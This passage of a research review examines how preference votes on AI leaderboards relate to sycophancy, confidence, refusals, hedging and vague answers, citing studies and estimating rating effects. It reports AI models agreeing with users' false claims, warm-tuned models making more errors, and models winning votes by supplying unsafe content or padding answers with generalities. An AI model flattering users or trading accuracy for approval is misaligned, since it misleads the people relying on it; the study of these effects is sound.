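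This assumes that every prompt contains a claim. Bhattacharjee and colleagues kept 12,759 of at most 50,000 sampled battles, so at least about a quarter of the prompts contained one. If voters split evenly on the rest, the lead falls to about 8 points. The same arithmetic gives these results for narrower cases.

| Advantage of one model over an equal rival | Lead where the case applies | Lead over all prompts |
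|---|---|---|
| More agreeable whenever the answers differ | 30 points | 8 points |
| More agreeable, high-stakes claims only | 57 points | not estimated |
| More agreeable, invalid moral claims only | 83 points | under 4 points |
| Wrongly agrees whenever only one answer does | 7 points | 2 points |
| Avoids wrongly contradicting the user whenever only one answer does so | 14 points | 4 points |

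About 18% of the Arena battles with a claim touched on moral or interpersonal matters. If a quarter of all prompts contain a claim, that is less than 5% of prompts. Even if every one of those claims were invalid, the 83-point advantage for invalid moral claims would shrink to under 4 points across the whole leaderboard. A separate ranking for personal advice would not dilute the advantage this way.

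All these figures assume that the correlation between agreement and votes is causal, so they could be too high. They also assume a model that gives the more agreeable answer in every unequal pair. A model that did so in three-quarters of those pairs would gain half as much, or about 4 points overall. The figures could also be too low, because more than a quarter of prompts may contain claims and noisy grading may hide part of the preference. An 8-point advantage could change the order of closely ranked models, but it is much smaller than the 49 points that separated two versions of GPT-4 in late 2023.

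The evidence therefore doesn't show that people simply vote for flattery. The Arena study measured agreement, not praise, so it cannot show how voters treat a compliment attached to a correct answer. Much of the preference for agreement comes from cases where the user was right, and agreeing with a user who is wrong gives a model a small advantage. A developer seeking votes would gain about twice as much by stopping a model from contradicting users who are right as by making it agree with users who are wrong.

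## Do voters reward or punish hedging, doubt and refusal?

Most of the evidence shows that voters mark down evasion they can see. A non-committal answer might win votes because it contains no error for the voter to notice and no opinion to dislike, but someone who asks a question usually wants an answer, and the rival model in a battle may have given one. The penalty for visible evasion varies a great deal between a refusal, an admission of doubt and a balanced answer, and there is much less evidence about evasion that is harder to spot.

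### Confidence and avoidance in Arena's votes

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, built a tool for finding which traits go with winning votes. They sampled 10,000 English conversations that Arena collected between June and August 2024, and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash compare the two answers in each. For each of 40 traits, such as "makes more confident statements", Gemini marked the answer that showed more of it, or marked neither or both. The researchers then checked how often the voter chose the marked answer.

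They measure the match with Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for agreement beyond chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of battles won by the answer marked as having more of the trait, and p_e is the share expected by chance. With two answers in random order, p_e is 0.5, so κ = 2p_o − 1. Kappa is 1 if the marked answer always wins, 0 if it wins half the time, and −1 if it always loses.

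A trait can have a high kappa and hardly ever occur. Offensive answers had a kappa of +0.74 in this sample, but Gemini found a difference in offensiveness in only 70 of the 10,000 battles. Findeis and colleagues therefore multiply kappa by relevance, the share of battles in which Gemini picked one answer over the other:

strength = κ × relevance

Strength can be converted to Arena's scale. If a model showed more of a trait than an otherwise equal rival every time the two differed, its expected win rate would be 50% plus half the strength. The win rates and leads below are calculated from the published kappas and strengths.

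| Trait | Battles where answers differ | Win rate of the answer with more of it | Strength | Implied lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 96% | 58% | +0.16 | 56 points |
| More factually correct | 30% | 68% | +0.11 | 38 points |
| More confident | 43% | 62% | +0.10 | 35 points |
| Agrees more with the user | 11% | 66% | +0.04 | 14 points |
| Compliments the user's question | 17% | 57% | +0.02 | 7 points |
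| Admits limits or uncertainty | 27% | 41% | −0.05 | −17 points |
| Refuses to answer | 7% | 13% | −0.05 | −17 points |
| More avoidant tone | 11% | 17% | −0.07 | −24 points |

Answers that avoid the question or refuse lose heavily. Refusals won about one battle in eight but were rare, so their overall effect is small. Admitting uncertainty is much more common, but voters mind it much less, so its overall effect is equally small.

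The table also gives some evidence on flattery, which the earlier studies of agreement in Arena did not measure. Responses that complimented the user's question were slightly more likely to win, an association about half as large as the one for agreeing with the user.

These are all correlations, and the traits overlap. Gemini tended to mark the same answers as avoidant and as refusing, so adding the two penalties would count some battles twice. It also tended to mark confident answers as longer and more factually correct, so a voter who seems to reward confidence may be rewarding detail or accuracy.

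Gemini's labels are less reliable for some traits than for others. Two of the researchers labelled 101 battles by hand for ten traits. Gemini's labels matched theirs every time on which answer refused or was more avoidant, though the sample contained few such answers. For confidence the match was 84%, but the two researchers agreed with each other in only 67% of the pairs where both saw a difference. For factual correctness Gemini's labels matched their combined judgement just 64% of the time, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Admitting uncertainty was not one of the ten traits, so nobody has checked the figure for it in this way.

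### Refusals

The refusal penalty is severe, which raises the question of what users had asked for. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) analyzed the votes without choosing the traits in advance. They turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one answer's numbers from the other's. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to rebuild these differences from 32 features, using about four for any one pair.

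The features start as unlabeled numbers, so an AI model read five pairs of answers in which a feature was prominent and described how the two answers differed. Another model applied the description to 300 other pairs, and the team kept only descriptions that matched the feature's values. The team then used a logistic regression to estimate how each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, holding the difference in word count constant. They tried to remove prompts with a correct answer, such as mathematics and coding questions, because correctness might decide those votes. The results therefore apply to open-ended requests.

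On Arena, refusing the user's request lowered the predicted win rate by 31 percentage points, and this feature appeared in 16% of pairs. The penalty was smaller and the feature more common than Findeis and colleagues found, probably because the feature also includes partial refusals. Multiplying the penalty by the frequency gives an overall effect of about 0.05 (0.31 × 0.16), which is close to theirs.

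Movva and colleagues read the pairs in which this feature was most prominent and found models correctly refusing toxic requests. The other answer often supplied the unsafe material, and voters overwhelmingly chose the less safe answer. Answers that avoided sexual roleplay or descriptions lost another 14 points. Much of Arena's refusal penalty therefore comes from people who asked for material a model was right to withhold and preferred the model that supplied it. Their votes may be good evidence of what they wanted, but show little about how voters treat an honest "I don't know".

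The penalty for refusing also depends on who is judging. Movva and colleagues found the reverse in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of crowdworkers' choices, where answers that went along with violent or illegal requests lost 14 points against answers that refused. Findeis and colleagues found a strength of +0.01 for refusals in MultiPref, a dataset in which annotators judged answers to prompts taken from earlier collections. People may mind a refusal less when someone else wrote the request.

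*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, October 2026) looks more closely at wording, using a third dataset, PRISM. Crowdworkers recruited in late 2023 each held several conversations with models drawn from a pool of 21. They could discuss anything in some conversations and were asked to discuss their values or a controversial subject in others. At the start of each conversation, up to four models answered the same prompt, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. The paper analyses 29,347 of these ratings from 1,396 people.

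They compared only answers that the same person had received to the same prompt, so a generous rater or an easy question could not affect the result. They then used a regression to estimate how much each of 12 text features contributed to the rating, controlling for which model wrote the answer and where it appeared on the screen. Each figure below is the change in rating for a one-standard-deviation increase in the feature, roughly a typical difference between answers to the same prompt.

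| Feature of the answer | Change in rating |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Similarity in meaning to the prompt | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Phrases presenting several viewpoints | +0.65 |
| Phrases of praise or validation | +0.09 |
| Cautions and caveats | +0.05 |
| Names and numbers per 100 words | −0.51 |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | −2.14 |

The refusal penalty is clear, with a standard error of only 0.20, but small compared with the 52-point range between the best and worst rated answers in a typical conversation. It also covers more than refusals, because Chen and colleagues counted phrases such as "as an AI" and "I do not have personal opinions", which can open a helpful answer. A model that declined to answer outright may have lost more than this average.

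Cautions, including advice to consult a professional and mentions of risk or harm, made no detectable difference. People did not rate answers containing them as any safer either. The finding counts against the idea that a model gains or loses votes by adding warnings to its answers.

Later in the conversations, participants chose between two answers from the same model. Refusal language still lowered ratings in these pairs, by 0.81 points. The penalty therefore cannot be due only to the models that refused most being worse in other ways.

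Raters seem to differ a good deal in how much they penalize refusals. Chen and colleagues estimated that the penalty has a standard deviation of 3.43 points between people, which is larger than the average penalty, so some people may be indifferent to refusals or even like them. A leaderboard with different voters could measure a different penalty.

Refusals can change a ranking only if some models refuse more than others. Findeis and colleagues compared ten newer models with OpenAI's GPT-4o on 500 ordinary Arena prompts, and none differed from it in refusals by more than 0.02 in strength. They had dropped 29 of the 5,000 comparisons because an answer failed, was refused or came back empty, but that is too few to matter much. They had also removed offensive prompts. So refusals probably do little to separate current models on everyday requests, but they could matter more on requests near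 the limits of what developers allow.

Confidence is harder to compare. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was far more confident than GPT-4o when Gemini was the annotator, with a strength of +0.57, but the figure fell to +0.07 when Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was the annotator. A leaderboard operator would therefore get very different estimates of how much confidence was helping a particular model, depending on the annotator.

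### Admitting ignorance

Safety refusals and admissions of ignorance both leave the user without an answer, but they serve different purposes. In Arena's votes, the answer that expressed more uncertainty won 41% of the time. In HH-RLHF, Movva and colleagues found that expressing uncertainty or deflecting lowered a response's win rate by 14 percentage points. But Findeis and colleagues found almost no effect in PRISM (−0.01) or MultiPref (+0.01).

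These figures combine different kinds of answer, such as a correct date with a note that sources disagree by a year, and a bare statement that the model cannot help. The studies also do not record whether the doubt was justified, so they cannot show how often voters preferred a made-up answer to an honest admission of ignorance.

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, tested something close to this in an experiment with 599 people. They took questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, and avoided polarising subjects such as politics and religion. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a correct answer to each question, which the researchers checked by hand, and then a false answer based on it so that the two would look alike. The refusal was a single sentence saying the system was unable to answer.

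Each participant went through 18 questions in one of five groups. One group used a system that never refused. The other four used a system that refused either occasionally or often, with or without giving a reason. The reason was either that the system lacked relevant information or that its information conflicted. Participants rated their satisfaction with each response and the accuracy of the answers they received.

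People were most satisfied with correct answers and least satisfied with refusals. False answers fell in between, even though people rated them as less accurate than correct ones. This doesn't mean that people knowingly preferred a falsehood, since they could find an answer less convincing without deciding it was wrong.

People were more satisfied with occasional refusals when the system gave a reason, but reasons did not help when refusals were frequent. Even with reasons, people whose system occasionally refused were slightly less satisfied on average over the 18 questions than people whose system always answered. Explaining why a model abstained could therefore reduce the penalty for abstaining, at least if the model seldom abstains, but probably would not remove it.

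Nahar and colleagues also examined whether a system that admits when it doesn't know might make up for the loss by earning more trust in the answers it does give. Participants rated those answers as no more accurate than the answers of a system that never refused. Such trust is even less likely to develop on Arena, which draws a new pair of anonymous models for each prompt. A voter who sees a model abstain once has no chance to discover that its other answers are reliable.

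People with a high need for cognitive closure, meaning a strong preference for definite answers over ambiguity, gave lower overall ratings to systems that refused to answer. They were also worse at telling correct answers from false ones. If such people vote often, their votes would increase the advantage of a model that always guesses.

Unlike voters in a battle, participants in the experiment rated responses one at a time, so nobody had to choose between a false answer and an honest refusal. The researchers also supplied the questions, and participants who did not need the information had little reason to worry about a wrong answer. The refusals were much shorter than the answers, and people may have disliked getting only one sentence. A model that says it is unsure and then explains what it does know might do better. Earlier research that Nahar and colleagues review found that people do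 not necessarily react badly when advisers express uncertainty, although phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" made users rely less on a language model.

### Balanced answers to contested questions

The best evidence that voters sometimes reward a non-committal answer comes from PRISM's conversations about subjects such as abortion and religion, where Movva and colleagues found that people preferred a model that engaged with the question without taking sides.

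| Feature of answers in PRISM | Change in win rate |
|---|---|
| Addresses a question about abortion with substantive information | +11 points |
| Keeps a neutral, formal tone and avoids partisan language | +9 points |
| Asserts definite opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 points |
| Declines to express personal opinions on controversial topics | −14 points |

A model answering a question about abortion would thus gain by calmly explaining the law and the main arguments. It would lose by saying which side is right, and would tend to lose more by saying that it doesn't discuss its opinions. An answer that explains the arguments well doesn't commit to a final judgement, but it can still make many claims that a reader could check.

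The analysis by Chen and colleagues gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Answers with phrases that present several viewpoints, such as "critics" or "on the other hand", received slightly higher ratings. The effect disappeared when participants compared two answers from the same model (0.01 points), so it may have come from other qualities of the models that used such phrases. Refusal language lowered ratings by 1.18 points less in conversations about controversial topics than in those where participants could discuss anything. People seem to find "as an AI, I have no opinion" more acceptable when they ask about a subject such as religion than when they ask for something like a recipe.

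Both analyses use the same conversations, so neither independently confirms the other. PRISM's participants were also asked to discuss values and controversies, while Arena's visitors ask about anything they like. The preference for balance does not appear in every dataset. On Reddit, where Movva and colleagues used upvotes on comments as the preference data, definite and unqualified answers did 8 points better. In Community Alignment, a dataset built to capture differing values, saying that the answer depended on the user's preferences and circumstances made little difference (+1 point).

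None of these datasets separates contested questions from questions where a balanced answer would mislead, such as whether antibiotics cure colds. Researchers could separate them using the validity labels that Bhattacharjee and colleagues used to study agreement, if they also recorded whether each answer took a position.

### The long, friendly, vague answer

The penalties above apply to answers that openly refuse or admit doubt, but an answer can also avoid committing without doing either. Asked whether to take a new job, a model might write six warm paragraphs on how career decisions are personal, both options have merits and it's important to reflect on one's values. A count of refusal phrases would miss this, and an AI annotator looking for an avoidant tone might too. When Findeis and colleagues measured how avoidant OpenAI's GPT-5.1 was compared with GPT-4o, they got a strength of 0.01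 with Gemini as the annotator and 0.32 with Claude.

Such an answer could plausibly escape the penalty for an open "I don't know". Length was the strongest text feature in PRISM, and people rated longer answers as more factual and informative. Names and numbers, a crude sign that an answer contains something checkable, made no difference to how factual people thought it was and were associated with slightly lower ratings overall. If the effects add up, one standard deviation of extra length more than offsets two of refusal language. A model that replaced a short refusal with several paragraphs of generalities would gain from both the extra length and the absence of refusal language.

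Some findings about advice are also consistent with this. Among the answers Cheng and colleagues studied, the preferred ones were indirect slightly more often than the rejected ones. Movva and colleagues report that Reddit comments offering anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance did 10 points better.

Other results suggest that people notice when an answer avoids the question. Movva and colleagues found that direct, on-topic answers won more often across their datasets, by 36 points in Community Alignment. Annotators there also preferred practical steps to abstract advice about outlook, by 17 points. In PRISM, answers closer in meaning to the prompt got higher ratings, but a vague answer might also be close in meaning, because it can repeat the user's subject at length without resolving anything.

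For tuned models to gain much from vagueness, training would also have to make them vaguer. Movva and colleagues warn that training on HH-RLHF may instead teach a model to avoid expressing doubt at all, because the dataset's annotators disfavoured uncertainty and clarifying questions. They cite earlier work in which training on this dataset made models more overconfident. A model can be both overconfident and vague, since it can state platitudes with great assurance, but evidence that training makes models overconfident is not evidence that it makes them vague.

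To test the effect of vagueness directly, researchers could remove the checkable claims from a specific answer, keep its length and tone the same, and have people vote between the two versions. The datasets described here cannot isolate that effect, because vaguer answers also differ in length, warmth and the quality of the model that wrote them.

| Behaviour | Effect on votes or ratings | Strength of evidence |
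|---|---|---|
| Sounding confident | Small gain | Moderate: three datasets agree, but annotators differ over what counts as confident |
| Refusing a request | Large loss where it happens, small overall | Strong on Arena, though many of the requests were harmful |
| Admitting limits or uncertainty | Small loss on Arena, almost none in PRISM or MultiPref | Limited: justified and unjustified doubt are mixed |
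| Saying "I am unable to answer" where another system gives a false answer | Lower satisfaction | Moderate: one controlled experiment, without side-by-side votes |
| Adding cautions and caveats | No detectable effect | Moderate: one large dataset, based on counting phrases |
| Giving a balanced answer on a controversial topic | Small gain over taking sides or declining | Moderate for PRISM, unclear elsewhere |
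| Being vague at length in a friendly tone | Possibly no penalty | Weak: indirect evidence only |

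## Do models that win votes do worse where answers can be checked?

Habits that please voters can distort a ranking because voters often can't easily tell when an answer is wrong. People ask chatbots about things they don't know. Someone who asks for the date of a treaty and gets two different years cannot tell from the answers alone which is right. They could look it up, but an unpaid visitor has little reason to spend the time. The graduate students who rechecked Arena battles for Chiang and colleagues spent three to five minutes on each one.

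### What voters go by when they can't check

Suppose one of two answers is right and the other is wrong. Let n be the share of voters who notice the error and vote for the right answer. The other voters go by something else, such as length or an assured tone, and a share w of them choose the wrong answer. The right answer's share of the vote is then

P(right answer wins) = n + (1 − n)(1 − w)

If a third of voters notice the error and the rest split evenly, the right answer wins 67% of the time. If 60% of the rest prefer the wrong answer because it sounds better, the figure drops to 60%. If n is the share of voters who notice the error and w is the share of the rest who prefer the wrong answer, the wrong answer starts winning when w exceeds 0.5 / (1 − n), which is 75% in this example. If only one voter in ten notices the error, that threshold falls to about 56%. How an answer sounds therefore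 matters most on hard questions, where few people can see the mistake.

The first of those results is close to the 68% win rate on Arena for answers that Findeis and colleagues' AI annotator marked as more factually correct. That win rate does not establish that a third of Arena's voters notice errors, because the annotator was an unreliable judge of correctness and the answers it chose may have won for other reasons.

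Length is the best documented cue that voters could be using, since PRISM participants judged longer answers to be more factual. Formatting may work similarly. In the Arena sample that Findeis and colleagues studied, more structured formatting had the strongest positive association with winning (+0.17). By the conversion used for the other traits, a model that always had more structured formatting than an otherwise equal rival would lead by about 60 points. Giving more examples also had a positive association with winning (+0.10), while being more concise had a negative one (−0.09). Headings and examples can make answers easier to follow, but they can also make wrong answers look thorough.

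People with more expertise seem to rely on these features a little less. The MultiPref dataset contains two sets of choices by experts and two by non-experts. Findeis and colleagues measured how strongly each set favoured various traits, and did the same for the choices of an AI judge, GPT-4 Turbo.

| Answer has more of this trait | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | +0.30, +0.32 | +0.37, +0.37 | +0.38 |
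| Structured formatting | +0.22, +0.23 | +0.25, +0.26 | +0.29 |
| Formal language | +0.10, +0.11 | +0.12, +0.13 | +0.17 |

The non-experts favored longer answers more than the experts did, and the difference is too large to put down to chance. A model that always wrote more than an otherwise equal rival would lead by about 135 points among the non-experts and 111 among the experts. The experts' preference for length was still about twice as strong as the one in Arena's votes. These figures don't show how many errors either group caught.

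### How a guess can win votes and lose marks

Tests with known answers can rank two models differently from voters even when the models have roughly the same factual knowledge. Suppose Model C answers all of 100 factual questions and gets 70 right and 30 wrong. Model D gets 65 right and 10 wrong, and responds "I don't know" to the other 25. C is ahead if only right answers count. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one and "I don't know" scores zero, D is ahead, with 65 − 10 = 55 points to C's 70 − 30 = 40.

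The size of the penalty ought to depend on how much harm a wrong answer does. Let p be the probability that a model's answer is right and c the penalty for an error. An answer is then worth, on average,

p × 1 − (1 − p) × c

and an abstention is worth zero. The model should answer only if the first amount is positive, which happens when p is greater than c / (1 + c). An examiner who wants models to answer only when their confidence exceeds some threshold t can solve t = c / (1 + c) for the penalty:

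c = t / (1 − t)

The penalty is one point at a threshold of 50% and three points at 75%. The order of C and D changes with the threshold.

| Confidence needed to answer | Penalty for an error | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 70 | 65 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| 50% | 1 | 40 | 55 |
| 75% | 3 | −20 | 35 |
| 90% | 9 | −200 | −25 |

If C and D do equally well on the 75 questions that both answer, C gets 5 of the remaining 25 right, or 20%, which is why the two models tie at the 20% threshold. That accuracy might be acceptable in a pub quiz where a wrong guess has no penalty, but not when someone is asking about the dose of a drug. At a 90% threshold D does badly too, because only 65 of its 75 answers are right (87%) and it should have abstained more often.

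Suppose C and D meet in battles over the same 100 questions. Voters have no reason to favour either model on the 75 questions where they do equally well, so each wins half. On the other 25, C gives an answer and D admits that it doesn't know. In Arena's votes, the answer that admitted more uncertainty won 41% of the time. At that rate, C would win about 52% of battles overall and lead D by 16 rating points. If voters treated "I don't know" like a refusal, which won only 13% of the time, C would lead by about 65. The real margin would depend on how many of C's 20 wrong guesses voters recognised, but C could easily rank above D on the leaderboard while scoring below it on any test that deducts more than a quarter of a mark for a wrong answer.

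Some test designers do give credit for abstaining. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methods page of the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, describes AA-Omniscience, a 3,000-question knowledge test. The company's overall index counts a model's accuracy on this test separately from its rate of hallucinations (falsehoods presented as fact), and gives accuracy twice the weight. One way to calculate a hallucination rate is to divide the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model failed to get right, including those where it abstained. By that definition, C's rate is 100% because it never abstained, and D's is 10 out of 35, or 29%. With the same two-to-one weighting, C would score 47 and D 67.

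A test can also take into account how sure the model is. In November Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a score that does this for models that choose between fixed options. A right answer scores between 50 and 100 and a wrong one between 0 and 50, depending on the model's confidence. A confident mistake scores lower than a hesitant one. The company also words the "I don't know" option in ten ways, which makes it harder for a model to do well by recognising one familiar phrase.

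### What happens when researchers make a model warmer

C and D are invented. The best experimental evidence that a more pleasing manner can reduce accuracy comes from *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, a University of Oxford study in which Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) changed the tone of five models and tested what else changed. They took 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had donated and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's 3,667 replies to be warmer, with more empathy and informal, validating language. They told GPT-4o to keep the meaning and facts the same, and compared a sample of 50 rewrites with the originals.

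The team then trained each model, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies. They mainly compared each model before training with the same model after two passes through the data, when its warmth had almost levelled off. Human raters confirmed that the trained versions came across as warmer.

Both versions answered questions from four tests, and error rates rose on all of them.

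| Test | Subject | Average rise in error rate |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical knowledge | 8.6 points |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 8.4 points |
| Disinfo | Conspiracy theories | 5.4 points |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 4.9 points |

After adjusting for the test and the model, the researchers found that error rates rose by an average of 7.43 percentage points. The paper's abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than that average. But the relative increase was large, averaging 60%, because the original models were wrong on only 4% to 35% of questions, depending on the test.

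The team also added personal remarks to the questions. The gap between the warm and original versions widened to 11.9 points when the user said they were sad, and narrowed to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it. Anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference.

The most direct evidence on sycophancy comes from questions in which the user also stated a wrong answer, such as that London is the capital of France. Both the warm and original models made more mistakes on these questions, but the warm models were wrong 11 percentage points more often than the originals. The gap was 12.1 points when the user also added an emotional remark. A model that wins votes by being agreeable might be expected to fail this way, although the warm models also made more errors than the originals when the user stated no belief.

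Any further training can damage a model, so to test whether warmth was responsible, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style, direct and without emotion. These cold models had error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower than the originals, and consistently lower than the warm models. The warm models also wrote shorter answers, averaging 734 characters against 877, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

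The warm models had not become generally less capable either. They did about as well as before on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on MMLU. A developer who ran only these two tests on the larger models would have missed the problem. Ordinary mathematics problems contain no false claim for a model to agree with. A test for sycophancy in mathematics would instead ask for something impossible, such as a proof that two odd numbers add up to an odd number, and check whether the model objected or produced a "proof".

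Prompting models to be warm, instead of training them to be, had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect. With the warmth instructions in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), performance on questions containing false beliefs fell by up to 14 points for one model and 12 for another.

#### Would the warm model win?

Ibrahim and colleagues did not ask people to vote between the warm and original versions, so their experiment measures the loss in accuracy but not any gain in popularity. Under the voting formula, a small gain could offset that loss. Suppose the warm model is wrong on an extra 7.43% of factual questions, all of which the original gets right, and a third of voters notice each error and choose the original, while the others split evenly. The errors alone would lower the warm model's score by only about 9 points on Arena's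 scale. It could make up those points by winning 51.3% of the votes not decided by a noticed error.

Warmth might be worth that much to voters, but the warm models' shorter answers would count against them because voters strongly favor long ones, and someone asking when something happened may not care whether the model is friendly. Researchers could settle the question with the models they already have by asking people to vote between the two versions of each.

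Current chatbots may not suffer the same loss. All five models date from 2024, and the researchers trained them only to imitate warm replies. Developers have more elaborate methods, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement. They also note that messages combining a personal disclosure, an emotional cue and a factual question may be rare in practice.

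#### Sympathy without giving way

A model can sound sympathetic without agreeing with the user. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, studied the two separately. They gave nine models questions with and without a fictional description of the user, which included details such as age, job and personality. Another model, GPT-4o mini, then compared the answers.

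Information about the user made the models more emotionally validating and more deferential in their wording. But on 250 requests for personal advice, it also made them less likely to accept the user's framing of the problem, and they used the information to suggest another way of looking at it. On 250 Reddit disputes in which the forum had blamed the writer, the models' tone again softened, but how they assigned responsibility did not detectably change.

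In debates, by contrast, the models became more open to the user's position when they had a description of the user. In another test, a model had to defend a position against a second model for ten rounds. It abandoned the position more often when the second model's arguments drew on invented personal experience.

On factual questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, descriptions of the user did not systematically make the models more sycophantic. The models changed their answers when the user challenged them, whoever the user was. This differs from the Oxford result, but the Oxford study trained its models, which changes their habits in every conversation, while this one gave them a paragraph about the user to adapt to. Together, the two studies suggest that judging a model by its friendly tone is a poor substitute for directly measuring whether it gives in to users on facts.

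### How Arena's favourites do on other tests

The models at the very top of Arena also do well on tests with right answers, which would not be expected if winning votes usually came at the expense of accuracy. Souissi (2026), in *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus*, reported that in early November Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led both Arena and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was one point behind on the index and also ranked high on Arena.

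The table below lists index scores beside Arena's scores for 9 to 15 November, which come from *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on the leaderboard by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The index scores for Carbon, Opus and Kimi come from Souissi. Those for Argon and GLM come from the October launch of the index's current version, when Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Opus at 58.

| Model | Developer | Arena rank | Arena score | Intelligence Index |
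|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 1 | 1526 | 60 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 2 | 1522 | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4 | 1507 | 59 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 24 | 1485 | 46 |
| GLM-5.3 | Zhipu | 28 | 1482 | 32 |

These models rank in nearly the same order on both measures, and the linear correlation between the scores is 0.78. But with only five models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.98, so the data are compatible with anything from a moderate negative correlation to a nearly perfect positive one. The sample is also not representative, because it consists of models for which both scores were available.

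The gaps between the models are more informative than their order. Carbon scores almost twice as high as GLM-5.3 on the index, but its 44-point lead on Arena means voters would prefer it to GLM-5.3 only about 56% of the time. Kimi K3.1 Pro is 14 points above GLM-5.3 on the index and only 3 on Arena, which is practically a tie. The gaps on Arena would shrink like this if voters overlooked errors, or if the prompts were easy enough for all the models to answer well.

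Opus led Argon by about 9 points on the index, but Argon led by 15 on Arena, equivalent to Argon winning 52% of their battles. Opus 5.5 also had October's best score on AA-Omniscience, a narrower test of knowledge. It scored 48, beating Argon and Meta's Muse Wonder, although those two ranked second and third on Arena. Muse Wonder's Arena lead over Opus was only 4 points, however, and could easily be due to chance.

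OpenAI's models do better in standardised tests than in human preferences, a pattern that critics of voting would expect and that Souissi calls a paradox. In October GPT-6 Astra scored 57 on the index and GPT-6.1 Sol 55, both above Argon. Yet in the week of the table, models from Google, Meta and Anthropic filled the first eight places on Arena.

Less agreeable answers could explain that result, but so could several other things. Coding and science make up half the index, and the models carry out most of those tasks as agents, using tools over many steps. Only a quarter of the index consists of plain questions like those in a typical Arena battle. A developer that concentrated on agents would do better on the index than on Arena, however agreeable its chatbot was. One of the index's nine tests also involves taste, because it compares pieces of work partly on presentation.

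How much a model thinks before answering also affects its score. Opus 5.5 scored 35 on the index at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, a wider gap than the one between Opus and Kimi in the table. Arena listed Opus at "high", while the October index score was for "max". A fair comparison would use the same setting for both.

A developer's newer model can also rank below its older ones. In the same week, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were in Arena's top eight, while Opus 4.8 was 27th with 1482 points. A week later, IT之家 reported that Opus 4.6 was tied with Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 at 1503 points. Votes alone cannot show whether a newer model is less capable in conversation or just less likeable.

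To separate those possibilities, a researcher would need at least each model's Arena score, its accuracy on a test that credits abstention, and its rate of wrong agreement. If agreeableness distorts the ranking, models that wrongly agree more often should have higher Arena scores than equally accurate models that do so less often. A simple correlation between votes and accuracy cannot show this, because the estimated distortion from agreement across all Arena prompts is 8 points, which is too small to detect among the much larger differences in skill.

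### A leaderboard where condescension went with success

One small comparison of models' manner and rank points away from sycophancy. *Opus 5.5 is the most condescending model* (micjm, end of November 2026) examined about 3,000 battles from Agent Duel, micjm's own leaderboard for coding agents, which are models that write and edit programs for the user. Prompted by a complaint that Opus 5.5 was condescending, micjm removed the models' names and had an automated judge called Jev decide which of the two closing messages in each battle was more condescending. micjm then treated each decision as a battle to calculate a condescension score for each of the 12 active models.

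Opus 5.5 came first, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol came last. More condescending models also tended to rank higher with voters (correlation 0.57). The correlation should have been negative if voters on this leaderboard had mainly rewarded deference.

The evidence is thin, though. A correlation of 0.57 means that condescension could account for about a third of the variation in the models' scores (0.57² = 0.32), but with only 12 models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from roughly zero to 0.86. If condescension and scores were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would still occur about one time in twenty (p = 0.052). Even that calculation assumes the models are independent, but models from the same developer probably share their manner and much of their ability.

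The difference in manner was also slight. When Jev could answer "neither", it did so 95% of the time. If that rate holds for all 3,000 battles, only about 150 contained a noticeable difference, an average of 25 per model.

micjm considered three explanations. Voters might like confidence, which Jev had mistaken for condescension. They might actually like a condescending tone. Or more capable models might be both more condescending and better at the work. A second round of judging found that confidence did not rise with a model's rank, which counts against the first explanation. The third needs no taste for condescension at all, and it would be easy to check by comparing models that complete the same share of coding tasks. It is also plausible for this kind of leaderboard, because someone who asks an agent for a working program can run it before voting.

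## Has tuning for votes made models more agreeable?

A developer can make a model more agreeable without intending or noticing it. Suppose a company trains ten equally competent versions of a chatbot that differ slightly in manner, enters them all in Arena under code names, and releases the one with the highest score. If voters lean towards agreeable answers, the released version will tend to be one of the more agreeable ones. If the next model starts from that version, the effects of small preferences can build up.

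Choosing models by votes favors every trait voters like. In Arena's 2024 votes, length and formatting were much more strongly associated with winning than agreement or compliments were. Tuning for votes should therefore make answers longer and more formatted more reliably than it makes them sycophantic.

### Private testing before release

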